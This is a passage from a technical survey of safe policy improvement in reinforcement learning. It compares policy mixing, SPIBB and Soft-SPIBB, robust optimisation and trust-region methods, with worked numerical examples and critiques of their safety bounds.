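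Two earlier algorithms, OptPess-LP and DOPE, also keep every episode safe and can handle limits on any kind of cost. Li and colleagues report bounds for both in which the term that grows with K is divided by ζ. For DOPE, that term is √(H⁶S²AK)/ζ, so a strict tolerance slows it down for as long as it runs.

A lower bound by Yang and others shows that safety must add regret of order H³SAΔ/(ζ(ζ + Δ)), even under the weaker condition on the running total. Li and colleagues describe their own result as matching this up to a constant, but the 1/ζ² part of their bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of 1 + Δ/ζ. That factor is 11 when the baseline is 1 below the optimum (Δ = 1) and the tolerance ζ is 0.1, so a method with less regret may be possible when the tolerance is tight.

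The Õ notation hides enormous constants. The proof limits the number of episodes in which StepMix runs anything other than the optimistic policy, but the limit contains the factor 4608e²⁶, about 9 × 10¹⁴. Even for a task with five states, five actions and three steps, the limit is more than 10¹⁶ episodes at any possible tolerance. It shows how the number of these episodes grows, but it can't be used to predict how long StepMix would take to settle on the optimistic policy.

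Li and colleagues simulated random tasks of that size, with a baseline that picks better actions more often. BPI-UCBVI, a learner without a safety condition, found the optimal policy but fell below the safety threshold in early episodes. StepMix and EpsMix also found the optimal policy and never fell below the threshold. They stayed on the baseline at first, for longer when the threshold was higher, but moved off it within the simulated runs. EpsMix was slightly faster. The results were much the same when the algorithms had to learn their baseline from a log of 5,000 or 8,000 episodes.

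A second test, with four states and two actions, compared the two mixing algorithms with DOPE and OptPess-LP. All four stayed within the limit. DOPE left the baseline first but ended with much higher regret than the mixing algorithms, and OptPess-LP never left the baseline. These averages come from ten runs on tasks with three steps, so they are weak evidence about long tasks, where lower bounds are harder to tighten.

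### Candidates from a simulator

StepMix learns about the real system from scratch, whereas Ni and Kamgarpour do most of the learning in a simulator and use real episodes mainly to identify which simulated policy fits. Their safety condition is separate from the reward. At each step the system receives a constraint score between −1 and 1, and a policy is feasible if the expected discounted sum of these scores, its constraint value, is at least zero. They use a safe policy that is feasible with a margin of at least ξ in every simulated task, instead of a baseline with a known return.

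The simulator generates many versions of the task, for instance with different amounts of friction. The algorithm keeps enough of them that almost any new version lies within a small distance ε of one it has kept. It computes a nearly optimal policy for each kept version and records the reward and constraint value that the simulator predicts.

In the real system, the method mixes the candidate with the highest predicted reward with the safe policy, choosing one of the two at random for each episode and starting at α = 0. It compares the average reward and constraint value of the real episodes with the predictions for the mixture. If either differs from its prediction by more than chance and ε can explain, the method drops the candidate and starts again at α = 0 with the next one. If both stay within that margin for long enough, it raises α.

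The first increase has to allow for the worst. Let v be the predicted constraint value of the safe policy. Leaving out ε, the check at α = 0 establishes that the real value lies between v/2 and 3v/2. The candidate's own value can't be below −1/(1 − γ), so the mixture is certain to be feasible if

(1 − α) v/2 − α/(1 − γ) ≥ 0

With v = 1 and γ = 0.9, the largest weight that satisfies this is 0.5/10.5 = 1/21, or about 0.048.

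Later increases rely on the check just passed. The constraint value of a per-episode mixture is a straight line in α. At α = 0 it is at most 3v/2, and at the current α, surviving the check means that it is at least (1 − α)v/2. Extending the steepest line that fits both facts until it reaches zero gives the next weight:

α_next = 3α / (2 + α)

Each successful check therefore multiplies the odds α/(1 − α) by 1.5. The weight α rises from 0.048 to 0.070 and then 0.101, passes one half at the ninth value and exceeds 0.9 at the fourteenth.

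An imperfect simulator adds bε/v to the denominator, where b = 4/(1 − γ) + 8γ/(1 − γ)² + 9. The weight then approaches 1 − bε/v instead of 1, and the distance between 1/α and its limit shrinks at each check by the factor

C = 2/3 + bε/(3v)

(The formula for C in the main text of the paper lacks the ε. With γ = 0.9 and v = 1 that would make C about 257 and the weights would shrink, but the appendix has the correct version.)

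At γ = 0.9, b is 769, so the simulator has to be extremely accurate. The proof requires 2bε ≤ ξ, so for a margin ξ of 1, ε can be at most 0.00065. This means the matching simulated task can put no more than 0.065% of the probability on the wrong next states. At that limit, α only approaches 0.5. For α to approach 0.99, ε would have to be 0.000013.

The checks also take a long time. At α = 0, with a million episodes planned and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 58,000 episodes before the first increase. If the candidate uses its whole safety allowance, as optimal policies under a constraint often do, the mixture's margin shrinks as α rises, so each check takes longer. Raising α above one half would then take nearly 900,000 episodes.

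Some of this cost is unavoidable. Up to logarithms, Ni and Kamgarpour prove that the number of real samples their method needs to come within ε′ of the optimal reward is

N / (ξ² ε′² (1 − γ)⁵)

where N is the number of simulated tasks needed to cover most of the possibilities. They also construct a family of tasks in which no algorithm can manage with fewer. Halving the safety margin thus quadruples the data needed in the hardest cases. The number of states doesn't appear, which is the benefit of the simulator. The benefit disappears if the tasks vary in many independent ways, because N then becomes huge.

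Ni and Kamgarpour tried the method on a seven-by-seven grid with unsafe cells, where moves sometimes went in a random direction. The tasks differed only in how often that happened. The best route was a short cut between unsafe cells when random moves were rare, and a detour along the edge when they were more common. In ten test tasks, the method had about half the regret of the best of three rivals, and all four methods stayed safe when started from the same policy. Finding the right candidate was about as easy as it could be, because the tasks differed in only one number. The guarantee also requires the real task to come from the distribution that the simulator samples, and without that even the supposedly safe policy may be unsafe.

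### Mixtures that exist only in the proof

A system with a very large number of states can't keep a separate count for each. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. Its algorithm keeps every episode safe with high probability, and the regret depends on d but not on the number of states. The proof relies on a mixture of the safe policy and a candidate, although the algorithm never runs one.

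The difficulty is that a cautious learner accepts only policies that look safe even under pessimistic estimates, and early on the optimal policy may not be among them. The proof needs some policy that passes and is still good enough to compare with the optimum. A mixture of the safe policy and the optimal one does the job. In the simplest version of the problem, with one decision per episode, its weight on the optimal policy can be as high as

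α = m / (m + u)

where m is the safe policy's margin after a deduction for uncertainty and u is the uncertainty about the optimal policy. If m is 0.8 and u is 3.2, α is 0.2. When more data have cut u to 0.2, α is 0.8. The first weight of Ni and Kamgarpour has the same form, with the worst possible constraint value in place of the uncertainty.

This mixture is one of the policies the learner may choose from, although nobody could run it deliberately, since the optimal policy is unknown. With a large enough bonus for uncertainty, its score is at least the optimal policy's true return. The learner picks the policy with the highest score, so its loss can't exceed its remaining uncertainty, which shrinks with experience.

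The multi-step algorithm runs a policy that favours actions with a high total of estimated reward plus λ times estimated safety. It searches by repeated halving for a small λ that still passes the pessimistic test. If even a very large λ fails, it runs the safe policy instead. Kitamura and colleagues show that the number of episodes in which this happens grows only with the logarithm of K. So an algorithm can keep every episode safe without running a mixture, although it still needs the safe policy as a starting point.

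### Exploring in a better direction

With a fixed baseline and candidate, α only determines how far to move along the line between them. Zhu and Kveton (2021) show in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* that a safe policy off that line can gather better data. They study the common practice on online platforms of following the baseline most of the time and otherwise picking an action uniformly at random.

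In their example there are three actions, and the baseline takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The new policy must earn at least 80% of what the baseline earns, whatever the rewards turn out to be, as long as none is negative. This means that every action must keep at least 80% of its baseline probability, because all the reward might come from that one action. The third action therefore needs at least 0.48, which limits the weight on random choice to α = 0.45:

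| Policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Least that safety allows | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Best mixture with random choice | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.48 |
| Best safe policy | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

The more often a policy takes an action, the more precisely its reward can be estimated, so the rarest action determines how many trials are needed. The rarest action has a probability of 0.26 under the best safe policy, compared with 0.205 under the mixture, so reaching the same precision takes 21% fewer trials. The mixture is less efficient because a third of its random choices go to action 3, which is already common.

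To find the better policy, Zhu and Kveton multiply every baseline probability by 0.8, which frees 0.2 of the total probability. They then add this to the rarest action until it is as likely as the next rarest, and raise the two together until the 0.2 is used up. They prove that no safe policy can give its rarest action a higher probability. If past data limit what the rewards can be, the policy can cut an action below 80% of its baseline probability, provided that better actions are certain to make up for the lost reward.

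This objection applies to mixing when it is used to collect data about every action. The example has no states, and its candidate is random choice rather than a learned policy that someone hopes to adopt. A shop that only wants to know whether the pop-up beats the banner has no reason to try its other adverts equally often. But if it hasn't yet decided which advert to test, a single α is a poor way to allocate the limited number of visitors it can experiment on.

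## Should the weight be the same in every state?

A single α treats all states alike, but most logs cover some states much better than others. Suppose half the shop's visitors use phones and half use computers. The phone log contains thousands of pop-ups, which show that a visitor who always sees them is worth $1 more than one who always sees the banner. The computer log contains only three, so there the pop-up could lose up to $4 per visitor. With one weight for everybody, the average change per visitor could be as bad as

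α (½ × 1 − ½ × 4) = −1.5α

If the shop uses a single weight and accepts no expected loss, it must choose α = 0 and give up a guaranteed gain on phones. If it could instead set α = 1 on phones and α = 0 on computers, it would be sure to gain 50 cents per visitor. Accepting a loss of 50 cents lets the shop raise the single weight to one third. That is still too low for phones, and it shows a third of computer users an advert that the shop knows almost nothing about.

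A per-step mixture can instead use a separate weight α(s) for each state. Any policy fits this description if we treat it as its own candidate and set α(s) = 1 everywhere. Calling a method a mixture with state-dependent weights is therefore informative only if we also specify the candidate.

### Comparing both policies in the same world

Petrik and colleagues let the optimisation choose the weights and the candidate together. The bounds e(s,a) on the model error leave a set of possible worlds, which are all the transition probabilities P that lie within e(s,a) of the learned ones. Their method looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline:

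max_π min_P [J(π, P) − J(π_b, P)]

The baseline's gain over itself is zero in every possible world, so the best guaranteed gain is never negative. If the real system is one of those worlds, the chosen policy performs at least as well as the baseline, with no tolerance for a shortfall. The researchers call choosing a policy this way "minimising the robust baseline regret".

Both returns in the formula come from the same world, and one of the paper's examples shows why that matters. The candidate's first choice earns 1 more than the baseline's. Both policies then take the same action, which earns +10 in one possible world and −10 in the other, so the candidate's total is 11 or −9 and the baseline's is 10 or −10. Robust optimisation that accepts or rejects a whole policy would compare the candidate's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, and keep the baseline, even though the candidate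 is better by 1 in both worlds.

A second example shows that the best policy may have to randomise. There are two routes, and the first ends with a choice between two final actions. The baseline takes the first route and then the worse final action.

| Policy | Return in world 1 | Return in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| First route, better final action | 3 | 1 |
| Second route | 2 | 2 |

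Taking the first route and then the better final action gains 1 in world 1 and nothing in world 2, and the second route does the reverse. No deterministic policy guarantees any gain, but choosing each route with probability 1/2 gains 1/2 in both worlds.

This policy is a mixture with state-dependent weights, where α is 1/2 at the first choice and 1 at the second. Its candidate takes the second route and would take the better final action. If α were the same at both choices, a per-step mixture would gain α(1 − α) in world 1 and α in world 2, so it could guarantee a gain of at most 1/4. A per-episode mixture would guarantee no gain, because the candidate on its own gains nothing in world 1.

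Petrik and colleagues also limit how far their policy can fall short of the optimal one. The shortfall is at most

(2γR_max/(1 − γ)²) · (ē* + ē_b)

where ē* and ē_b are the average model errors along the paths of the optimal policy and the baseline in the real system. It is also never more than the baseline's own shortfall. The corresponding limit for someone who trusts the model completely uses the largest error anywhere, so a single badly covered corner of the problem can ruin it.

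### A hard problem and a shortcut

Petrik and colleagues prove that this optimisation is NP-hard, even when the policy is fixed and only the worst world has to be found. If only that policy's return mattered, one could work out the worst outcome of each action separately. But a world that is bad for the new policy may be bad for the baseline too, so the worst world for the difference has to lower the new policy's return while keeping the baseline's high. The proof shows that a fast method for finding this world could also solve Boolean satisfiability, the standard hard problem in logic.

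The difficulty disappears if the transition probabilities of the baseline's actions are certain. The baseline's return is then the same in every world, so we only need to maximise the new policy's worst return, which takes polynomial time. The approximate algorithm assumes this certainty. It sets e(s,a) to zero for the baseline's actions and keeps the bounds for all others, so it departs from the baseline only where another action looks better even in its worst case. This simpler problem always has a deterministic solution. Petrik and colleagues also assume a deterministic baseline, so α(s) is 0 or 1 in each state, and the algorithm cannot use the kind of hedge that gained 1/2 above.

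Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline has some chance of taking each action, the algorithm sets every error to zero and relies entirely on the model. They add that the algorithm needs a further test to keep its safety guarantee, and that this test consistently failed in their experiments.

Petrik and colleagues tried the algorithm on two simulated problems. The first was a grid representing customers of a website. One dimension was the stage of a customer's visit, and the other included their satisfaction, which the baseline ignored. With few samples, the algorithm did much better than the alternatives, while the model's optimal policy could be far worse than the baseline. The samples came from random actions, so the algorithm did well without any reason to expect the model to be more accurate for the baseline's actions than for others.

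In the second problem, a trader with a battery bought and sold energy at changing prices. The physics of the battery was known, so only the movements between ten price levels had to be learned, instead of the outcomes of 1,000 state-action pairs. Low prices were common in the data and high prices were rare. The baseline was a policy computed with three price levels. The algorithm had the best results in most cases by departing from the baseline at well-observed prices and following it at the others. Each result is an average of only five runs, compared with 40 for the grid.

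### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues replace the robust optimisation with a count. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), treats an action as rare in a state if the log contains fewer than N∧ examples of it there. Each rare action keeps its baseline probability, and the remaining probability goes to the common action with the highest estimated value. SPIBB then recalculates the values in the learned model and reassigns the probability, repeating both steps until the policy stops changing.

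An early version of the paper by Laroche and colleagues works through one state, along with two variants of the rule:

| Action | Estimated value | Rare? | Baseline | SPIBB | Never raise rare actions | Ban rare actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | no | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | no | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Action 4 looks best, but there is too little evidence for it, so SPIBB leaves its probability at 0.2. In the shop, where the baseline never shows pop-ups and the log contains only three, SPIBB would not show any either.

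Banning rare actions can be worse, even though it sounds safer. Laroche and colleagues tested it with a baseline that tended to move along the walls of a grid, where a random slip could be costly. The better moves, away from the wall, were rare in the log. With logs of certain sizes, the ban removed those moves and performance dropped sharply.

One can run SPIBB by drawing an action from the baseline, taking it if it is rare, and otherwise taking the best common action. The weight on the new policy is then 0 or 1, but it depends on the action drawn as well as the state. In the table, the resulting policy puts weight 0.7 on action 3 and weight 0.3 on the baseline restricted to its rare actions. No mixture that gives positive weight to the complete baseline can produce this policy, because the probability of action 2 has dropped to zero. SPIBB sets α(s) = 0 in states where all actions are rare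 and α(s) = 1 in states where all are common.

### How large a count the guarantee needs

With probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy loses no more than the following amount relative to the baseline:

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N∧) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b)]

V_max is the largest possible absolute value of a return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the bracketed term is the gain that the model predicts. The user chooses N∧, so the theorem holds for a log of any size. If an action's count in a state is below N∧, SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for that action there.

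For the 25-state grid of Laroche and colleagues, with γ = 0.95, V_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 25.6. At N∧ = 5, the first term is then

80 × √(2 × 25.6/5) = 256

The baseline earns 0.4 and returns can't be negative, so no policy can lose more than 0.4. If the model predicts no gain, N∧ must exceed two million before the theorem rules out any possible loss, and it must reach 33 million to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. Even if the model predicts a gain of 0.2, the largest possible here, that guarantee still requires 3.6 million. If the log is smaller than the threshold, every action counts as rare and SPIBB returns the baseline.

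*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) derived a sharper bound. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) quotes a formula from that line of work, and this formula reduces the 33 million to about 13 million.

Laroche and colleagues mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20 in their main tests on small problems. The theorem gives no useful guarantee at those values, so the case for using SPIBB in practice depends on experiments. This limit is easy to overlook. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), for example, uses the same kind of threshold in games with several players and states that performance then cannot fall below the baseline, which is more than the theorem guarantees even with a large threshold.

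### How SPIBB did in experiments

The experiments are fairly convincing. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random logs and measured both the overall average result and the average of the worst 1%. On the grid, with N∧ = 5, the variant that never raises the probability of rare actions stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1%. The variant with the proof did slightly worse and could fall a little below the baseline when logs contained only ten runs. Both variants' overall averages were close to the best of all the methods tested.

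The variant's success depends partly on which policy collected the data. A sensible baseline rarely takes bad actions, so an action that is rare in its log is probably bad, and the variant benefits from being free to drop it. When the log was collected with random actions instead, the version with the proof did slightly better. In that test, neither version was completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the log held at most 20 runs.

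On the random problems with a nearly optimal baseline, Laroche and colleagues judged only the SPIBB methods safe in the worst 1% of runs. With a weak baseline, SPIBB was too cautious on small logs.

The same researchers adapted SPIBB to the simulated helicopter, where exact counts are impossible because positions and speeds are continuous. They let each recorded step count partly towards similar states, depending on its distance from them. A neural network trained with this rule beat the baseline on average at any threshold of 1 or more. At thresholds of 8 or more, the worst tenth of its runs also beat the baseline's worst tenth. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and a good distance measure may be harder to find for other tasks.

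### An error budget instead of a threshold

With a threshold of 20, SPIBB can't touch an action that appears 19 times in the log and can change one that appears 20 times as much as it likes. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this sharp cut-off with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, allows any change as long as, in every state,

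Σ_a e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here e(s,a) is an error bound that shrinks as one over the square root of the count, and ε is the budget. Moving probability to a rarely observed action uses much more of the budget than moving it between two well-observed actions.

Suppose the error bounds for the four actions in the table are 0.8 for the rare actions and 0.2 for the common ones. With a budget of ε = 0.1, the best choice is to move 0.25 of the probability from action 2 to action 3. This uses 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.1 of the budget and raises the estimated value by 0.25. Moving probability from action 2 to action 4 gains twice as much per unit, but uses 1 per unit of the budget instead of 0.4, so the budget allows a move of only 0.1, which gains 0.2.

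A mixture with a fixed candidate can use the same budget. Its distance from the baseline is proportional to α(s), so the largest weight it can have is

α(s) = min{1, ε / Σ_a e(s,a) |π_c(a|s) − π_b(a|s)|}

This is perhaps the most direct way to make α depend on the data, since halving all the errors in a state doubles its weight. If the candidate always takes action 4, the sum is 0.86 and α(s) is 0.12, so the gain is only 0.16. Soft-SPIBB gains more because it also chooses the direction of the change. Soft-SPIBB is a mixture with state-dependent weights only in the loose sense that each state has its own limit on the distance from the baseline.

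### The flaw in the safety proof

Nadjahi and colleagues gave two safety theorems. One applies only if the new policy is at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the baseline's action values. Soft-SPIBB doesn't enforce this condition once it repeats its improvement step. The other theorem drops this condition but assumes that the error bound at the next state and action is, on average, less than 1/γ times the present one.

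Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this assumption fails in very simple cases. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the log contains N visits to the first state, each final state gets N/n visits on average. The error bounds are inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so the average bound at the next step is at least √n times the present one. With two final states, this factor is at least √2, which exceeds 1/γ whenever γ is above 0.71. The researchers also checked the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, they never found a baseline and log that met the assumption everywhere.

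Their repair is to enforce the condition of the first theorem. Let Q̂(s,a) be the average return that the log shows after action a in state s. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

Σ_a π(a|s) Q̂(s,a) ≥ Σ_a π_b(a|s) Q̂(s,a)

The proof follows quickly from the performance difference lemma. At each step, the new policy's expected advantage is the sum of [π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)] times the true action value. With Q̂ in place of the true value, this sum can't be negative. With probability 1 − δ, every Q̂ is within e(s,a)V_max of the truth, so the budget limits the total error at each step to εV_max. Adding this up over discounted time gives

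J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − εV_max/(1 − γ)

The repaired guarantee is sound but again very demanding. With γ = 0.95 and returns of at most 1, a tolerance of 0.1 means ε = 0.005. In a problem with 50 states and four actions, 1,000 observations of each of two actions would then allow the policy to move less than 2% of the probability from one to the other. Scholl and colleagues used ε = 2 and δ = 1 in their experiments on such problems, which allows a loss of 40 times the largest possible return and sets the confidence level to zero.

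### Comparing the restrictions

Scholl and colleagues compared nine methods on two benchmarks, running each method 10,000 times. The first was the set of random problems with a nearly optimal baseline. In the second, a boat on a river received more reward the closer it stayed to a waterfall, but returned to the start if it went over. The baseline steered for the middle of the river and took random actions 10% of the time so that the log would include some other actions.

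Methods that restrict the policy, such as SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB, were generally safer in the worst 1% of runs, especially with small logs. Methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions had the best average results. One of these penalty methods was an exception. On the random problems, it also had the best worst-case results once there were about 100 recorded runs, but on the river its average was among the lowest.

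Within the SPIBB family, the best method on both problems was a version of Soft-SPIBB that counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. This version has no safety proof. The extra condition in the repaired algorithm made it only slightly worse than the original Soft-SPIBB. Scholl and colleagues chose the best settings for each method separately on each problem, which someone with only a log can't do.

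### Sharing data between states

Actions in different states often depend on the same unknown quantity. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same everywhere. Engelen and colleagues use this to learn more from the same log. Their version of SPIBB requires knowing which state-action pairs have the same transition probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. It pools the observations from those pairs, both to estimate the model and to decide which actions are rare. If 100 pairs share one slip probability, five observations of each count as 500, which is above a threshold of 200 that no pair would reach alone.

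A second technique removes actions before looking at any data. It discards an action if the best possible result after taking it is worse than the worst possible result after taking another. This requires a list of the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. A more exact check with a logic solver took six hours to examine one action in one state of the grid, and another solver hadn't finished after twelve.

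They tested the first two techniques on five problems, with 1,024 random logs of each size. Pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 on the grid and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced it by about as much in two other problems and had no effect in the remaining three.

Pooling can make losses worse, because a wrong estimate affects many states at once. In three of the problems, the worst runs fell below the baseline, and they fell further with pooling than without it. A higher threshold reduced these losses. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses were within the theorem's tolerance. In rock-paper-scissors, though, that tolerance was 41 at N∧ = 200 and 19 at N∧ = 1,000. A game has 20 rounds. If each round is worth at most one point either way, two policies can differ by at most 40, so a tolerance of 41 allows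 any possible loss.

### Weights that depend on the possible gain

Besides the amount of data, the weight can depend on how much the actions differ in value. Where two actions are almost equally good, changing the policy gains little. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Wright (2016), in *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm*, use larger weights where the estimated values of the actions differ more. They build on conservative policy iteration, which gives the greedy policy the same small weight α in every state.

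Their update is

π(a|s) = ν(a|s) [1 + k Δ(s,a)]

where Δ(s,a) is the estimated value of action a minus the average value under ν. The auxiliary policy ν is slightly worse than the baseline, and the method picks it so that k = 1 gives a policy with the same return as the baseline. Larger values of k then improve on it. The limit on k is that no probability may become negative.

For example, suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability in every state. In one state, the actions have values of 0.4 and 0.6, the largest difference in any state. The suggested k, one over the largest Δ, is 9.1. The better action's probability then rises from 0.5 to 0.90. In another state, where the values are 0.49 and 0.51, it rises only to 0.54. Mixing the baseline with the greedy policy gives the same probabilities if α(s) is 0.80 in the first state and 0.08 in the second.

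With three or more actions, the second-best action can gain probability too, so the update is generally not a mixture of the baseline and the greedy policy, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge. The update lies on the straight line from ν through the k = 1 policy, beyond that policy. It therefore puts a negative weight, 1 − k, on ν and is not a mixture of those two policies either.

When the baseline's values are exact, the update is guaranteed to improve the return, and the guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the action values under ν. On a chain of 50 states, the method found the optimal policy in fewer than ten updates, compared with 274 for one of the 2013 versions of safe policy iteration. The 2013 work also proposed a separate weight for each state, but according to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, these weights required a lot of computation and had not been shown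 to improve results.

The method can't improve a baseline that never randomises, because the variance is then zero. It also requires rewards that don't depend on the action, and good value estimates. On a four-state chain, a version that estimated each quantity from a single simulated run failed to improve the policy. The weights depend on how far apart the estimated values are but don't account for the number of observations behind them, so an overestimate from three lucky observations makes the step larger.

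## How does mixing compare with tests, robust optimisation and penalties?

A mixture limits how often the system follows the candidate. Another approach is to plan with pessimistic estimates and adopt the resulting policy completely, but only if its pessimistic return beats the baseline's return. Chow and colleagues describe two main ways to do this. Both use the learned model and its error bounds e(s,a), and assume that the user knows the baseline's return.

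### Adopting or rejecting a whole policy

The reward-adjusted model keeps the learned transition probabilities but lowers every reward:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) − (γR_max/(1 − γ)) e(s,a)

The method subtracts the simulation bound from the reward at every step, so no policy's return in the adjusted model can exceed its true return. It then finds the best policy in this model and adopts it if that policy's adjusted return is higher than the baseline's. Otherwise, it keeps the baseline.

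A robust Markov decision process keeps the rewards unchanged and considers all transition probabilities within the error bounds. The planner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return and compares that return with the baseline's return. It can easily find the worst case for a single action by moving up to e(s,a)/2 of the probability from the next states with the highest values to the one with the lowest. It does this for every action in every state, updates the values and repeats until they converge.

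The two methods can need very different amounts of data. In the earlier case of 39 pop-ups and 26 returning visitors, e = 0.43. The reward adjustment deducts 54 × 0.43, or about $23, from the $6 that a pop-up earns, and so rejects it. In the robust model, the lowest possible return rate is 2/3 − 0.43/2 = 0.45. Always showing the pop-up is worth just over $10 even at that rate, so the shop adopts it. The reward adjustment would need about 5,400 pop-ups with the same return rate to accept the pop-up, because its deduction treats errors as if they could turn a visitor worth $60 into one worth −$60.

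With the same 39 observations, the Kakade–Langford bound allowed only a very small weight, but the robust method can adopt the pop-up fully because it calculates the long-run effect in each possible world. With only three observations, mixing has the advantage. The robust method rejects the pop-up, but a shop that tolerates a 50-cent loss can still show it to 12.5% of visitors by mixing.

If the error bounds hold, neither the robust method nor the reward adjustment can return a policy worse than the baseline. Chow and colleagues also bound how far each method's result can fall short of the optimal policy. Both bounds are the same as the one for robust baseline regret, except that they leave out the term for the baseline's error, ē_b, so they are no reason to prefer the robust method. But a policy's worst-case return is never lower than its return in the adjusted model, so the robust method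 succeeds whenever the reward adjustment does. It takes more computation, of order |A||S|³ log|S|/(1 − γ) instead of |A||S|²/(1 − γ). In a simulation of website customers, the reward adjustment was safe but overly cautious, and the robust method was much less cautious.

Chow and colleagues add a method that maximises the model's predicted return among policies whose worst-case return is high enough. The policy needs a simulation running alongside the real system to choose actions. They say that this method can succeed where the robust one fails, but if every policy's worst-case return is below the baseline's, no policy meets this method's constraint either. When some policies do meet it, the method can pick one of them with a higher predicted return.

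### Worst cases from different worlds

Such a test can reject even the optimal policy. In the previous section's example from Petrik and colleagues, the optimal candidate's return is 1 higher than the baseline's in both worlds. It still fails, because the test compares its worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10. The baseline would fail the same test against itself, because its worst return is −10 and its best is 10. If the uncertain reward were 1,000 instead of 10, the candidate would still be better by 1 but would fail by 1,999.

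The robust method's test can reject a better candidate even when the baseline's return is known. If that return is 10, the real world must be the one in which the candidate earns 11. But the method still uses the candidate's worst return over both worlds, which is −9, and keeps the baseline. To avoid this, it would have to discard the worlds that contradict the known return before taking the worst case.

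Mixing has the same weakness when α comes from separate bounds on the two returns. With a tolerance of 1, the rule for per-episode mixtures gives α = 1/(10 + 9), or about 0.05, although every weight up to 1 is safe here. Minimising the robust baseline regret avoids the problem, but that calculation is NP-hard.

### Trust regions

Another family of methods limits how far the new policy may move from the baseline. One measure of this is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities in a state. For a mixture, π_α − π_b = α(π_c − π_b), so

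TV(π_α, π_b) = α · TV(π_c, π_b) ≤ α

A mixture therefore never moves more than α of the probability, whatever the candidate does.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the Kakade–Langford bound to any policy that stays this close. If two policies are within α of each other in every state, one can draw their actions jointly so that they agree with probability at least 1 − α. The earlier proof then works almost unchanged and gives

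J(π) ≥ J(π_b) + 𝔸/(1 − γ) − 4γεα²/(1 − γ)²

where 𝔸 is the policy advantage of π, α is the largest total variation distance in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any single action. Schulman and colleagues wanted this extension because they considered mixtures "unwieldy and restrictive in practice". A neural network can make a small change by adjusting its parameters, while a mixture has to keep both networks.

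They then replaced the total variation distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

Pinsker's inequality states that TV² ≤ KL/2, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance. The converse is false. The shop's baseline never shows the pop-up, so a mixture with α = 0.1 has a total variation distance of 0.1 from the baseline, but KL(π_α‖π_b) is infinite because it contains the term 0.1 × ln(0.1/0).

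In the other direction, KL(π_b‖π_α) is only ln(1/0.9) = 0.105, and for any mixture it is at most −ln(1 − α). *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the improvement guarantee holds with either direction, because Pinsker's inequality applies to both. But a limit on KL(π‖π_b) forbids every action that the baseline never takes, whereas a limit on KL(π_b‖π), the direction in the 2015 paper, allows such actions.

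Even there, new actions carry a large penalty. On the machine that wears out, the total variation bound guarantees a gain of 6.9 cents at α = 0.014. If the KL divergence replaces α², the penalty is at least 360α while the predicted gain is 10α, so the bound guarantees no improvement at any weight.

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead sets a fixed limit on the average KL divergence. In their experiments its policies tended to improve steadily, but it no longer has a useful guarantee. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses Pinsker's inequality to work out the worst case. At γ = 0.9, with a KL limit of 0.01 and advantages of up to 1, this kind of calculation gives a worst-case drop in return of 12.7 from a single update, which is more than the largest possible drop of 10 when rewards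 lie between 0 and 1.

### The risk in rarely tried actions

Policies at the same distance from the baseline can carry very different risks. Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus, in *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, show how the risk grows for actions that the baseline rarely takes. In their analysis, each action adds an amount proportional to

(π(a|s) − π_b(a|s))² / π_b(a|s)

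to the variance of the error in the predicted improvement. Raising an action's probability by 0.1 gives 0.02 if the baseline takes it half the time. If the baseline takes it 1% of the time, the result is 1, or 50 times as much.

The sum of this term over the actions is called the chi-squared divergence. It equals the variance of the probability ratio in importance sampling, so for a mixture it is again α²v, where v is the candidate's divergence from the baseline. v can be very large, and it is infinite if the candidate takes an action that the baseline never takes.

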